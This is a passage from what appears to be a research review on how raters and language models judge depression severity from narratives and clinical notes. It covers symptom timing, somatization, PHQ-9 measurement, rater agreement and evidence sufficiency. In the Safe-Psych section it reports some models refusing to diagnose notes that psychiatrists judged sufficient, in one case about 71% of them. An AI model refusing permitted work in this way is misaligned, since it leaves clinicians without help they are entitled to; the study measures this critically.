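Other researchers have also found it difficult to tell current depression from past depression. In *RSDD-Time*, MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues (2018) examined 598 Reddit posts chosen for an earlier dataset because the writer reported a diagnosis of depression. Annotators recorded when the diagnosis was made, using four bands from "up to two months ago" to "more than three years ago" and two categories for unspecified times. They separately judged whether the condition was still present.

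| State of the condition | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 254 | 42% |
| Probably current | 64 | 11% |
| Unknown | 225 | 38% |
| Probably past | 29 | 5% |
| Past | 26 | 4% |

Only 9% of the posts clearly or probably described a past condition, but the annotators could not tell for another 38%. A dataset that labels all 598 writers as currently depressed would be right for between about half and nine-tenths of them.

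The annotators agreed more on when the diagnosis took place (weighted kappa 0.64) than on whether the condition was current (0.41). On the second question, two annotators chose the same one of the five categories only 52% of the time. The annotators read only 300 characters on either side of the diagnosis statement, but MacAvaney and colleagues found that the full post rarely added anything useful.

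Part of the difficulty is deciding what "past" means. The *RSDD-Time* guidelines counted depression as past if medication had fully controlled it. A psychiatrist might reasonably say that a patient who is well only because of an antidepressant still has the illness. Dataset builders can choose either answer, but they need to give annotators a rule for such patients.

Clinical notes usually give more dates, but they create other problems. While preparing their study of Johns Hopkins notes, Li and colleagues noticed that their first prompt did not handle descriptions such as "depressed for several weeks but now improving", so they rewrote it to put the patient's current presentation first. The final prompt worked about as well on notes with a lot of copied text (weighted kappa 0.81) as on notes with less (0.86), and the difference was not statistically significant. This is encouraging because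 copied text is often out of date. However, they report no scores for the original prompt, so readers can't tell how much the change helped.

Some systems do not distinguish past symptoms from present ones. *Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia* acknowledges that its program would treat a patient's past suicidal thoughts as present. According to the paper, this should matter little in most notes, which focus on the patient's current state, but intake and discharge notes are exceptions. The Korean narratives respond to a request for a painful memory, so they focus on the past, and the same program could often make this mistake on them.

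In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) examined timing errors in much more detail. Their system uses a language model to turn a hospital discharge summary into a timeline. It gives each event an exact date, an approximate date, a "before admission" tag or, as a last resort, an "indeterminate" tag. Reviewers guided by two psychiatric clinicians checked all 15,891 events from 52 summaries and corrected 629 errors, 608 of which were about time. The error rate was about 4%, but 50 of the 52 summaries contained at least one timing error.

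In 175 of the errors, the system had attached a date to something that was already true before the patient arrived, usually a medication they took at home. An automated judge, a newer language model, missed 169 of these. Its total count of timing errors was still close to the human reviewers' (602 against 608) because it flagged many events that they had accepted, so comparing only the totals would have made it seem to perform well.

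These 175 errors involved medications and basic facts such as age, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model makes mistakes about mood. Many of the patients were also in the hospital mainly for medical or surgical reasons. But the finding does show that a model can extract nearly every fact correctly and still report old facts as current, and that a second model may not detect the error.

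Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), a different team, tested this more directly in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each of them twice in one session. The first interview covered their life history, including education, relationships, health and plans, and the second covered symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Three language models then assessed which symptoms were present in each transcript. The researchers instructed the models to use only evidence from the past two weeks and to answer "no" if they found none.

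Of the symptoms GPT-4 Turbo reported, 90% matched the interviewer's record on the symptom interviews, but only 37% did on the life histories. The researchers grouped the passages behind the false alarms by topic and found themes such as getting better and change, which suggested that the model had mistaken resolved distress for current distress despite the explicit two-week limit.

They did not count how many false alarms came from timing, and some of their examples have other causes. One speaker was talking about mental illness in the family, and another had needed tutoring. The models are also several generations old, so newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. The life histories were still useful, since GPT-4 Turbo's estimates from them correlated with the participants' PHQ-9 scores about as well as its estimates from the symptom interviews did (0.55 and 0.53). The life-history interview's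 questions about current sleep, appetite and relationships probably helped, and the Korean participants were not asked any such questions.

### What a labelling instruction can settle

Instructions for raters should state which period the grade covers and how to treat symptoms from outside it. They also need a rule for undated symptoms, which existing projects handle differently. The *RSDD-Time* annotators could mark a condition's state as unknown. Zhang and colleagues told their model never to guess a date and to tag undated long-standing conditions as "before admission".

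*EDA* (2026), which presents a depression screening system, instructs a reviewing model to check whether each symptom is current or historical. The model is told not to treat resolved illness or distress during past events as evidence of current depression, but to count an undated statement that someone has depression as positive.

That last rule is a defensible guess for social media posts. In *RSDD-Time*, 85% of the conditions that annotators could place in time were current or probably current, although the ones they could not place may have been different. The rule would suit the Korean narratives poorly, because their speakers had been asked to remember something.

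For narratives labelled with a PHQ-9 score, a suitable instruction might read:

> Grade how depressed the speaker was during the two weeks before the recording. Count a symptom only if the text places it in that period or describes it as continuing. Record earlier episodes, suicide attempts and losses separately, with any date or age the speaker gives. If the text does not show how the speaker was during those two weeks, mark the current grade as unknown.

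Under this instruction, psychiatrist B could no longer base a severe grade for narrative 15 on how often the speaker mentioned panic and depression. Both psychiatrists would have to decide what "haven't fully recovered" implies about the past two weeks, which is a much narrower question. The separate record would also still include the suicide attempts in narrative 11, even if a rater decides that they are over. A developer who wants to predict future risk might care more about that record than about the current grade.

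The instruction would help less with narrative 9. Two psychiatrists could follow it perfectly and agree only that they don't know how the speaker has been lately, and they might not even agree on that, because vague references to time can be read differently. For *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatrist and a language-processing researcher independently marked the time references in 500 summaries from a hospital in Taiwan. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.90 for calendar dates and 0.85 for ages, but only 0.47 for phrases such as "during childhood" or "a long time ago". The clinicians who wrote those summaries were trying to set out the course of an illness, and people recalling a painful memory have no reason to be that careful about time.

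Only the speaker can supply the missing information. An interviewer could ask when each event happened and how the past two weeks have been, waiting until the participant has recounted both memories so that the questions don't influence the narrative. If researchers stored the answers separately, they could still test what a model learns from just the memories. For the 3,699 narratives already collected, the PHQ-9 score may be the only record of those two weeks, and a rater who sees it is no longer judging from the text alone.

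## Bodily symptoms and somatization

A rater can know that a symptom is current without knowing what caused it. Tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite count towards depression, but arthritis or cancer treatment can also cause them. Most of the Korean participants were 60 or older, so bodily complaints were probably common among them. The two psychiatrists who reviewed DepressLLM's errors suggested that symptoms unrelated to mood had made some PHQ-9 scores too high, and that somatization had made another too low.

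### What somatization means

Somatization is the experience or expression of psychological distress mainly as bodily symptoms. For example, a man afraid of losing his job might see his doctor about headaches without mentioning the fear. A statement such as "I'm exhausted and my chest feels tight" could reflect somatization, but several other explanations can look the same in a transcript.

| Explanation | What it would mean for this speaker |
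|---|---|
| Physical illness | A heart condition causes both symptoms. |
| Bodily symptoms of depression | The exhaustion is one of the nine DSM symptoms and comes with low mood or loss of interest. The tight chest is not on the list. |
| Somatization | The speaker is distressed and feels or describes the distress mainly through the body. |
| Somatic symptom disorder | The speaker worries excessively about the symptoms or gives them excessive time and energy, usually for more than six months. |
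| Difficulty naming feelings (alexithymia) | The speaker senses that something is wrong but cannot tell whether it is sadness, fear or anger. |

More than one of these can be true. Somatic symptom disorder does not require the symptoms to be medically unexplained, so someone with heart disease can have it. It replaced somatization disorder, an older DSM diagnosis that did depend on a lack of medical explanation. ICD-10 also includes somatization disorder.

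"Somatization" has several meanings within depression research. In *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"*, Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013) distinguish three: emphasizing bodily complaints when seeking help, feeling bodily sensations unusually intensely, and reporting only bodily symptoms while denying any psychological distress.

The choice of definition greatly changes the results. Dere and colleagues describe a World Health Organization study that compared all three definitions among 1,146 primary care patients with major depression in 14 countries. Overall, 69% had reported only bodily symptoms to their doctor, ranging from 45% to 95% across centers. About half had several unexplained bodily symptoms, but only 11% denied having any psychological symptoms when interviewers asked directly. The last two figures did not vary significantly between centers.

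Part of the variation in what patients first reported was related to differences in health care between centers. Patients were more likely to report only bodily symptoms at centers where most people had no regular doctor. A patient who expects a short visit with an unfamiliar doctor may well start with a physical complaint, such as a headache.

### Opposite explanations for opposite errors

The speakers in narratives 1 and 14 both scored 5 on the PHQ-9, the lower cutoff for depression. But their stories were mostly cheerful, and the model predicted 0 for both. In narrative 1, a woman who had been through hardship and loss described enjoying her work, home and friends. The speaker in narrative 14 talked about family trips, passing an exam and getting over a father's death. The psychiatrists thought the first score probably reflected "non-mood symptoms" and attributed the second to factors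 unrelated to mood, which need not be bodily.

Narrative 7 had the opposite problem. The speaker had lost weight, struggled to breathe and felt the strength leave their hands and feet, but scored only 1 on the PHQ-9. The psychiatrists suggested the low score "may reflect somatization", perhaps because the speaker had mentioned diagnoses of somatization disorder and depression.

These explanations are compatible. Physical illness could add points for sleep and tiredness, while somatization could hide low mood. But if bodily symptoms can explain both high and low scores, they can explain almost any mismatch between a story and a questionnaire, so the explanations need evidence beyond the mismatch itself.

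There is little evidence of bodily symptoms in narratives 1 and 14. The phrases the model picked out from narrative 1 include the speaker's happiness at "being healthy enough to do these things", and the speaker in narrative 14 relieved stress through exercise. These details don't rule out poor sleep or an unmentioned ailment, but they hardly suggest either. Psychiatrist B also graded narrative 14 as mild, which matches its PHQ-9 score of 5, so there was no mismatch to explain on B's reading.

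Moon and colleagues report no follow-up interviews with these participants and publish PHQ-9 totals without the answers to each item, so the psychiatrists' explanations are hypotheses.

### Could somatization produce a score of 1?

The PHQ-9 partly measures bodily symptoms. *Psychometric Properties of the Nine-Item Personal Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* describes an analysis that divided the questionnaire's items into two groups. One group contained loss of interest, low mood, worthlessness and suicidal thoughts. The other, which the researchers called somatic, contained sleep, fatigue, appetite, concentration and movement.

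The five somatic items can contribute up to 15 of the 27 points, which is enough to reach the moderately severe band. Someone who expresses distress through exhaustion, insomnia and loss of appetite should therefore have a raised score, even if they deny feeling sad. If the speaker in narrative 7 had still been exhausted and unable to eat nearly every day, those two items would have added six points.

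A person who somatizes could still score very low on the PHQ-9 if their symptoms were not on it. The questionnaire has no items on pain, breathlessness, dizziness or weak limbs, so it does not cover two of the symptoms in narrative 7, trouble breathing and loss of strength.

But a score of 1 also means that the speaker reported almost no low mood or loss of interest. If they were moderately depressed, as psychiatrist B judged, they must have failed to recognize or report nearly all of their psychological symptoms. In the WHO study, only 11% of depressed patients denied such symptoms on direct questioning. That figure may be too low for this case, because the review covered only people whose questionnaires contradicted the model, and people who deny their symptoms would be more common among them. Patients may also answer an interviewer and a form differently.

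A simpler explanation is that the low score was right because the speaker, who reported improving under treatment, had largely recovered. The speaker also told the interviewer about the depression, which makes outright denial less likely, although people can accept a diagnosis and still overlook their current mood.

Narrative 3 better fits the idea of symptoms missing from the form. Its speaker scored 4 on the PHQ-9, which doesn't count pain, but said that "my body is in constant pain" and that every part of it hurt. The speaker also talked openly about sadness and worry, so the pain had not replaced the emotional complaints. The psychiatrists suspected misreporting and did not mention somatization.

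### Do illness and age inflate the score?

The explanation for narratives 1 and 14 is plausible for an individual. All seven of the invented widow's PHQ-9 points came from sleep, tiredness and appetite, and her interviewer attributed the poor sleep to a strained back. At a cutoff of 5, poor sleep nearly every day and tiredness on more than half the days are enough for a "depressed" label.

If this happened often, physically ill people would score higher on the bodily items than healthy people with similar levels of low mood and other psychological symptoms. *Evaluating context effects on PHQ-8 somatic item scores* (Hu, Carrier and colleagues, 2026) identified five studies that looked for this kind of difference. Four compared people with and without a medical illness, and one examined whether cancer patients with more bodily symptoms from their disease answered differently. None found an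 effect large enough to change total scores meaningfully.

One possible reason for this surprising result is that ill people who know a form is about depression might leave out tiredness that they blame on their illness. Hu and colleagues tested this in 851 people with scleroderma, an autoimmune disease that often causes fatigue, poor sleep and digestive trouble. Their average age was 62. About half completed the PHQ-8 as usual. The others first answered the items on sleep, fatigue and appetite, with no sign that these belonged to a depression questionnaire, and answered the remaining items later.

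If people had been holding back, the second group would have scored higher on the three bodily items. The groups' averages differed by only 0.05 points on a scale of 0 to 9 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.38), so knowing that the questions were about depression apparently made no difference.

Hu and colleagues offer two other possible reasons for the earlier findings, neither of which the experiment tested. People may get used to chronic symptoms and rate them as less severe than a healthy person would. Alternatively, physical illness and depression may share biological causes, such as inflammation, so that their bodily symptoms can't be clearly separated. The first idea resembles the psychiatrists' suggestion that the speaker in narrative 8, who asked, "Isn't everyone like this?", might have underreported symptoms out of resignation.

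Age does not seem to distort PHQ-9 scores much either. *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* found that scores were comparable across age groups in a nationally representative sample. The sleep item worked slightly differently for men and women, but the effect was too small to matter in practice.

These studies weaken the case for discounting PHQ-9 scores just because a participant is old or ill, but they don't show that any particular score of 5 reflects depression. Averages can hide people like the widow, and a one-point effect that would hardly matter when comparing group means can change a person's label at the cutoff. Most participants in the scleroderma experiment were white women from France, North America and Britain, and none were Korean.

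### Evidence from China and Korea

Psychiatrists often describe somatization as typical of East Asian patients. Much of this view comes from Arthur Kleinman's study of 100 Chinese patients with neurasthenia, a diagnosis centered on fatigue, poor sleep and pain. As Dere and colleagues recount, 87 of the 100 also met DSM-III criteria for some form of depression. Their chief complaints were headaches (90%), insomnia (78%), dizziness (73%) and pain (48%), and only 9% reported depressed mood. Of those four complaints, only insomnia is on the PHQ-9.

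Later comparisons found that cultural groups differed in which symptoms they emphasized. In one study, 60% of Malaysian Chinese outpatients named a bodily symptom as their main problem, compared with 13% of Australians of European descent. But on a symptom questionnaire, both groups reported a mixture of bodily and psychological symptoms.

Dere and colleagues compared individual symptoms in 175 outpatients in Changsha, China, and 107 Canadians of European descent in Toronto. In structured interviews, the Chinese patients had higher overall levels of typical bodily symptoms such as insomnia and fatigue. The Canadians were more likely to report two other bodily symptoms, sleeping too much (18% against 6%) and gaining weight (16% against 2%). When interviewers asked patients why they had come, similar shares of both groups brought up depressed mood.

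An earlier analysis of the same patients had found no difference in bodily symptoms on a self-report questionnaire. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how hard they found it to identify or describe their feelings. The Chinese patients tended to focus more on external events than on inner experience, which helped explain why they emphasized bodily symptoms. This habit of attention doesn't imply that they were unable to recognize sadness.

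The Changsha and Toronto patients differed more in psychological symptoms than in bodily ones, so some researchers suggest that Western patients may be the unusual ones because they describe distress in such psychological terms. Differences between the clinics could also have affected the comparison. Most Changsha patients referred themselves to a clinic for "neurosis", while doctors generally referred the Toronto patients to a depression clinic.

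Bodily complaints are also prominent in other groups, so somatization may be common in Korea without being distinctive to it. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* reviewed 14 papers on symptoms. Eight reported physical pain, but 12 reported low mood. *Perceptions, Reporting, and Responses to Depression Among Black Sub-Saharan African Immigrant Adults* cites a study in which participants endorsed poor sleep and fatigue about twice as often as depressed mood.

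The most direct Korean evidence comes from Choi, Chentsova-Dutton and Parrott (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress*. They asked 113 Korean students and 119 young Americans to write about a recent conflict or unfair treatment as if telling a friend or a therapist, and to consider how it had affected them physically or psychologically. A program then counted how often the participants used different kinds of words.

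| Words as a share of the text | Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Body (such as "ache" or "heart") | 0.84% | 0.42% |
| Sleep | 0.21% | 0.07% |
| Eating | 0.67% | 0.26% |
| Negative emotion | 3.61% | 2.86% |

The Koreans used more bodily words but also more negative emotional words, so they were not substituting bodily language for emotional language. However, a word count can't distinguish symptoms from figures of speech, such as the "pierced" chest of the bereaved mother in narrative 10.

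Choi and colleagues also describe *hwa-byung*, or "anger illness", a Korean syndrome that people associate with suppressed anger. It can involve a tight chest, shortness of breath, headaches, feelings of heat and a lump in the throat, along with low mood and anxiety. Most of its bodily symptoms are missing from the PHQ-9. A Korean reader might recognize the pattern, while a reader elsewhere might suspect heart or lung disease.

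In a second experiment, 84 Koreans and 79 Americans read stories about a failed job search and a conflict at work. In one version, the writer ended up feeling sad and depressed. In the other, the writer developed bodily symptoms such as headaches, dizziness and weight loss. Koreans felt more sympathy for the writer with bodily symptoms (3.56 against 3.09 on a six-point scale), but Americans' sympathy did not differ significantly between the versions. Readers in both countries judged the experiences slightly more serious in the bodily version.

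The result suggests that the words a speaker uses for distress can affect how serious it seems, although the study measured sympathy rather than severity grades, and its readers were not psychiatrists. This effect is unlikely to explain why A and B disagreed, since they work in the same country, but it could matter if annotators abroad labeled Korean texts. It is also unclear how far findings from people in their early twenties apply to a dataset in which most speakers are over 60.

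### Language models and bodily complaints

Language models sometimes confuse physical and psychological symptoms too. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (2026), psychiatrists interviewed 101 cancer patients and rated each patient from 0 to 3 on 39 items during the interview. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the same items from the Korean transcripts. Another psychiatrist reviewed every case where a model and the interviewer disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant.

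| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the interviewer | 248 | 301 | 355 |
| Transcript too ambiguous to decide | 97 | 88 | 118 |
| Rated too high after confusing physical and psychiatric symptoms | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Rated too low after confusing them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models confused bodily and psychiatric symptoms in only about 3% of the disagreements, but every one of these errors made the patient seem more distressed. They misjudged the severity criteria much more often. The models were prompted to give lower scores when the evidence was unclear, which may have kept the error counts down. All three models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

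The direction of these errors matches narrative 7, where DepressLLM cited the weight loss and inability to eat as signs of moderate depression, but not narratives 1 and 14, where the model predicted lower scores than the participants gave themselves. If those two speakers had bodily symptoms, they apparently said little about them, so the transcripts contained few bodily complaints for the model to misread.

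### Why two readers grade the same complaint differently

A hypothetical man with arthritis describes a month of low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness and poor appetite. A reader who counts every symptom finds five, enough for a depressive episode. A second reader thinks the arthritis explains the poor sleep and tiredness, counts three symptoms and grades him normal. The PHQ-9, like the first reader, counts symptoms whatever their cause. If the arthritis really is the cause, the second reader's count fits the DSM, which excludes symptoms due to a medical condition.

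A third reader might see the man's joint pain as partly an expression of distress and give him a higher depression grade than the first reader did. All three could still agree on what he said, when it happened and how many symptoms make an episode.

The bodily complaints in Narrative 8 are also ambiguous. The speaker said "my body doesn't keep up anymore" and "I just lie down at home a lot", which could describe aging, an illness, the loss of energy that comes with depression, or distress expressed through the body. The speaker also talked about wanting to die, so both psychiatrists had other reasons to judge the speaker depressed. Their comments don't show whether they interpreted the bodily complaints differently.

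An interviewer could settle much of this with a few questions:

- Did the bodily symptom begin with an illness or a new medicine, or when the person's mood changed?
- On days when the pain eases, do energy and interest come back?
- Has the person felt low or lost interest in the past two weeks, even if they consider the bodily problem more important?
- How much do they worry about the symptom itself?

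Medical records would help with the first question, though a physical examination might still be necessary. In the cancer study, the psychiatrists rated physical and psychiatric symptoms separately, and how much each kind interfered with the patient's life. When an independent psychiatrist re-rated 30 of the cases without seeing the original scores, the ICC was 0.91. That figure covers all 39 items, so it doesn't show how closely the psychiatrists agreed on bodily complaints. But it does suggest that psychiatrists can agree closely about patients with many physical symptoms when an interviewer has covered each one.

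The Korean participants' answers to the individual PHQ-9 items would be an easy place to start. If the five points in narratives 1 and 14 came entirely from sleep, fatigue and appetite, the psychiatrists' explanation would be more credible, though the cause of those symptoms would still be unknown. Points for low mood or hopelessness would count against it. The items would help less with narrative 7, because there is only one point to trace. Someone would have had to question that speaker to find out whether they had recovered or were overlooking a low mood.

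## When the text does not settle the answer

Two psychiatrists can grade the same transcript differently because one made a mistake, because they apply different standards, or because the transcript leaves the question open. The invented widow's account could lead to all three kinds of disagreement. A psychiatrist who overlooks the line about minding her grandson might assume that she still stays indoors, and a second reading would probably correct that. If one psychiatrist counts her poor sleep as a symptom of depression and another attributes it to her back, a shared rule would make them agree. But two psychiatrists who read carefully and follow the same rule could still disagree, because she doesn't say when her husband died and says little about her current mood.

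The widow's account is an indeterminate text, meaning that even a careful expert could justify more than one severity grade from it, or none. A rule can still make raters' labels match. If the guidelines require raters to treat every undated symptom as past, both psychiatrists will probably grade her normal without learning anything more about her.

### Matching grades on thin narratives

The psychiatrists in the Korean review gave identical grades to five narratives, but in their comments on three of them, they complained about how little information they had.

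| Narrative | PHQ-9 | Model's prediction | Model's confidence | Both psychiatrists | Their reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.957 | Normal | So little mention of distress that accurate assessment was difficult |
| 5 | 1 | 13 | 1.0 | Mild | Not enough content to assess mood |
| 12 | 1 | 24 | 1.0 | Moderate | Limited information on current mood |

The speaker in narrative 2 called life "truly fun and happy" and hardly mentioned anything painful, but had a PHQ-9 score of 6, which means they had some symptoms. Someone who never mentions sleep may sleep well or may just have had no reason to bring it up.

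In narrative 5, the speaker recalled a father who hit their mother almost every day, hard years before a divorce, and a son who had gone astray. The psychiatrists accepted the model's answer of "depressed" because of the childhood adversity. They inferred this from what is generally true of people with such childhoods, and any two psychiatrists who know the same research could make the same inference without learning anything about this speaker's mood. The two psychiatrists also work in the same university department and co-authored the study, so they may share other assumptions.

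In simpler tasks too, most annotators can agree on an answer that the text does not settle. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examines a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, 82 of 100 annotators accepted that technological advancement implies advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other ways.

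Matching grades therefore don't prove that a text is sufficient. Removing the thin texts also wouldn't necessarily make raters look more reliable. Without narratives 2, 5 and 12, the Korean psychiatrists' exact agreement would fall from 5 of 16 narratives to 2 of 13.

The model's confidence was no better as a guide to whether a narrative contained enough information. It was 1.0 for five of the sixteen narratives (5, 9, 11, 12 and 16). For the first four of these, the psychiatrists commented that the content was insufficient or the current mood unclear. In narrative 16, the speaker said there was "nothing to talk about", and the psychiatrists disagreed on the grade.

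This follows from how Moon and colleagues built the model. Every narrative in training came with a PHQ-9 score, and the model could not output that a text had too little information to score. It can assign all of the probability above the cutoff to a story full of violence and suicide attempts, even if the story contains nothing about the two weeks that the PHQ-9 covers.

Confidence is still useful on average, since the model did better on its confident predictions. But the psychiatrists reviewed only confident errors, so nobody knows how many of the confident correct answers were also based on texts with too little information.

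### How often the evidence runs out

In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often depression interviews contain enough evidence for their labels. They checked whether transcripts of interviews with 343 people were enough to decide if each person had each of eight symptoms. They counted a statement only if it was about the participant and the period that the questionnaire or rating scale covers, and was not later taken back. The evidence was absent or only partial for 82.8% of the 2,744 combinations of person and symptom.

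How often the evidence was sufficient depended heavily on the type of interview. It was sufficient for 74.1% of the combinations in a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, but for only 1.9% in E-DAIC, a larger collection related to DAIC-WOZ.

Establishing that a symptom was absent was also much harder than establishing that it was present. One clear statement about lying awake this week can show that someone has a sleep problem. Ruling out a sleep problem takes more evidence, because a person who falls asleep easily may still wake at four or sleep twelve hours a day. In Xu and colleagues' final results, no case had enough evidence that a symptom was absent. By that standard, a cheerful narrative such as number 2 could hardly ever be enough to establish that its speaker was well.

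The exact percentages are uncertain because language models made the judgments. Two people labeled 120 of the combinations without seeing the models' answers, and a third settled their differences. The resulting labels matched the models' combined answer 76.5% of the time. A language model had also reformatted the E-DAIC transcripts, and nobody had independently checked that this preserved the meaning. The 1.9% looks low, because Moon and colleagues found many explicit phrases about sleep and therapy in interviews of this kind. The large gap between the two collections is easier to believe, since a psychiatrist completing the Hamilton scale has to ask about each symptom.

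Xu and colleagues also found that agreement among language models can be misleading. Five model judges agreed well with one another (kappa 0.79), but they made so many of the same errors that together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, two psychiatrists independently read 1,048 anonymized notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania to build a benchmark called Safe-Psych. They first decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis. If it did, they chose an ICD-10 diagnosis and marked the earliest section of the note that would have justified it. If it did not, they recorded what was missing. A senior psychiatrist, working blind, settled their disagreements.

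The two psychiatrists agreed on sufficiency for 90.4% of the notes, with both judging 81% sufficient and 9% insufficient. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance but is less sensitive to one answer being very common. It was 0.87. Neither figure shows how unreliable the "insufficient" judgments were. Of the notes that at least one psychiatrist judged insufficient, both did so for only about half.

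These notes were also unusually informative. The researchers started with more than 100,000, selected about 6,000 that mentioned psychiatric and psychological examinations, and kept the longest of those. Still, at least one psychiatrist found nearly one note in five insufficient. The share would probably be higher for three-minute life stories.

Both psychiatrists diagnosed moderate recurrent depression in 92.4% of the notes where at least one did. The selection also helps explain this agreement, because psychiatrists diagnosed only notes they considered sufficient, so the calculation excluded notes that both had set aside.

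Many of the notes also reported scores on depression scales, in bands from mild to severe. A psychiatrist who reads that a patient scored between 15 and 23 on the Hamilton scale can largely infer the severity grade from that score. Across all diagnoses, the psychiatrists chose the same full ICD-10 code for 79.9% of the notes that both considered sufficient.

Note length alone may also affect agreement. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's severity scores for the Johns Hopkins notes with the average of their three psychiatrists' scores. Weighted kappa was 0.72 for notes below the median of 1,007 words and 0.92 for longer ones (P = 0.003). They suggest requiring a minimum length or a check that the note contains enough information, and having a person review sparse notes.

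Those two kappas measure agreement between a model and psychiatrists. Li and colleagues do not report whether the psychiatrists also agreed less with one another on short notes, so the result doesn't show that people found those notes harder to judge. Length is also only a rough guide to whether a text contains enough information for a judgment. Three sentences could cover the past two weeks, which ten pages about a childhood in the 1950s might leave out.

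### Diagnose, ask or abstain

Safe-Psych used the psychiatrists' judgments to test nine language models. In one test, the models saw each note one section at a time, starting with the symptoms at admission, then the psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's and psychologist's examinations, and other relevant diagnoses. A model was supposed to ask for clarification until it reached the section the psychiatrists had marked as sufficient, and then diagnose. If the note never became sufficient, the model was supposed to abstain at the end.

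The psychiatrists had marked these sections after reading the whole note. Hindsight may have led them to choose sections that were too early, which would make the test lenient. Even so, when the prompt did not mention clarifying or abstaining, most of the models' diagnoses came too soon. At the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases where it should have. Diagnoses made at the right point were more accurate than premature ones.

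In another test, the models received the complete note and were told they could abstain. The researchers ran this test five times for four of the models.

| Model | Diagnosed when the note was insufficient | Abstained when the note was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Med42-8B | 92% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 14% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69% | 21% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24% | 58% |

The models that diagnosed fewer insufficient notes also refused more of the sufficient ones. They seem to differ more in how cautious they are than in how well they can tell the two kinds of note apart. Even with the largest reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 71% of the sufficient notes in a version of the staged test that allowed abstaining. Stronger models released since then may do better.

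### Filling gaps and leaving them open

Clinicians can also answer too readily when information is missing. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) compared 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, with ten language models. Psychiatrists interviewed an actor who improvised three patients, one each with depression, mania and schizophrenia. The clinicians and models then rated 100 psychopathology items for each patient as absent, present or "not assessable". Three senior psychiatrists rated the interviews independently and then agreed on the correct answers.

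GPT-5.1, the model Lenz and colleagues analyzed most closely, matched the experts on 72% of the items, while the clinicians averaged 68%. The table below breaks down the errors across the 300 ratings, using the clinicians' most common answer for each.

| Experts' answer | Wrong answer given | Clinicians | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not assessable | Absent | 28 | 23 |
| Not assessable | Present | 16 | 10 |
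| Absent | Not assessable | 3 | 28 |
| Present | Not assessable | 2 | 9 |
| Absent | Present | 14 | 9 |
| Present | Absent | 6 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **69** | **84** |

Lenz and colleagues conclude that clinicians tended to infer symptoms without enough evidence. The table supports this for items that the experts rated absent. But the clinicians' most frequent error was to mark a symptom as absent when the interview did not give enough information to tell, apparently because they took silence as a "no". GPT-5.1 also made this error often, but it made the opposite error far more often than the clinicians did, marking 37 items "not assessable" that the experts had been able to rate.

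The comparison was uneven because the clinicians watched recordings with sound while the models read transcripts. Nine of the items, such as restlessness and blunted emotion, depend on observation. GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" in 63% of its ratings of these items, while "not assessable" was never the clinicians' most common answer. The experts had also watched the recordings, so a model that correctly found no evidence about restlessness in a transcript could still lose a point.

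On the remaining 91 items the gap was smaller. GPT-5.1 chose "not assessable" 19.4% of the time and the clinicians 11.4%. Some of that difference may come from the instructions, which told the models to rely only on the text. The study used just three interviews, all acted, so it can't show how often either kind of error occurs with real patients.

### One answer or every defensible answer

Most labeling projects use forced choice, which asks each rater for a single answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare this with asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They argue that forced choice mixes careless mistakes, real differences in interpretation, and raters' habits when choosing between two answers that both seem right.

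Suppose that ten psychiatrists read three texts and label each one "normal" or "depressed". Afterwards, they say which answers they could defend.

| Text | Chose normal | Chose depressed | Could defend only normal | Could defend only depressed | Could defend both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The forced choices for texts A and B are identical, but the psychiatrists are divided over text A, where a discussion of standards might help, and all agree that text B is open. Text C is as open as text B, but it looks like the easiest of the three because all ten psychiatrists resolved their doubt by choosing "depressed". Narrative 5 may be a real text of this kind, though nobody asked its two raters which other grades they would have accepted.

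The format also affects a model's score. If a model answers "normal" for text B, that answer is scored as wrong on a benchmark based on the majority choice, even though all ten psychiatrists found it defensible.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot in general reveal which answers raters find reasonable, even if the raters never make mistakes. When there are only two options, adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both seem reasonable solves the problem. In their simulations, one rating per text with "maybe" available was as useful for choosing between models as three forced choices.

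A single "maybe" is not enough for four severity grades, because it would cover both "normal or mild" and "anything from normal to severe". Raters could instead mark the lowest and highest grades they would defend, which gives ten possible answers. For the widow, a careful reader might mark normal to moderate.

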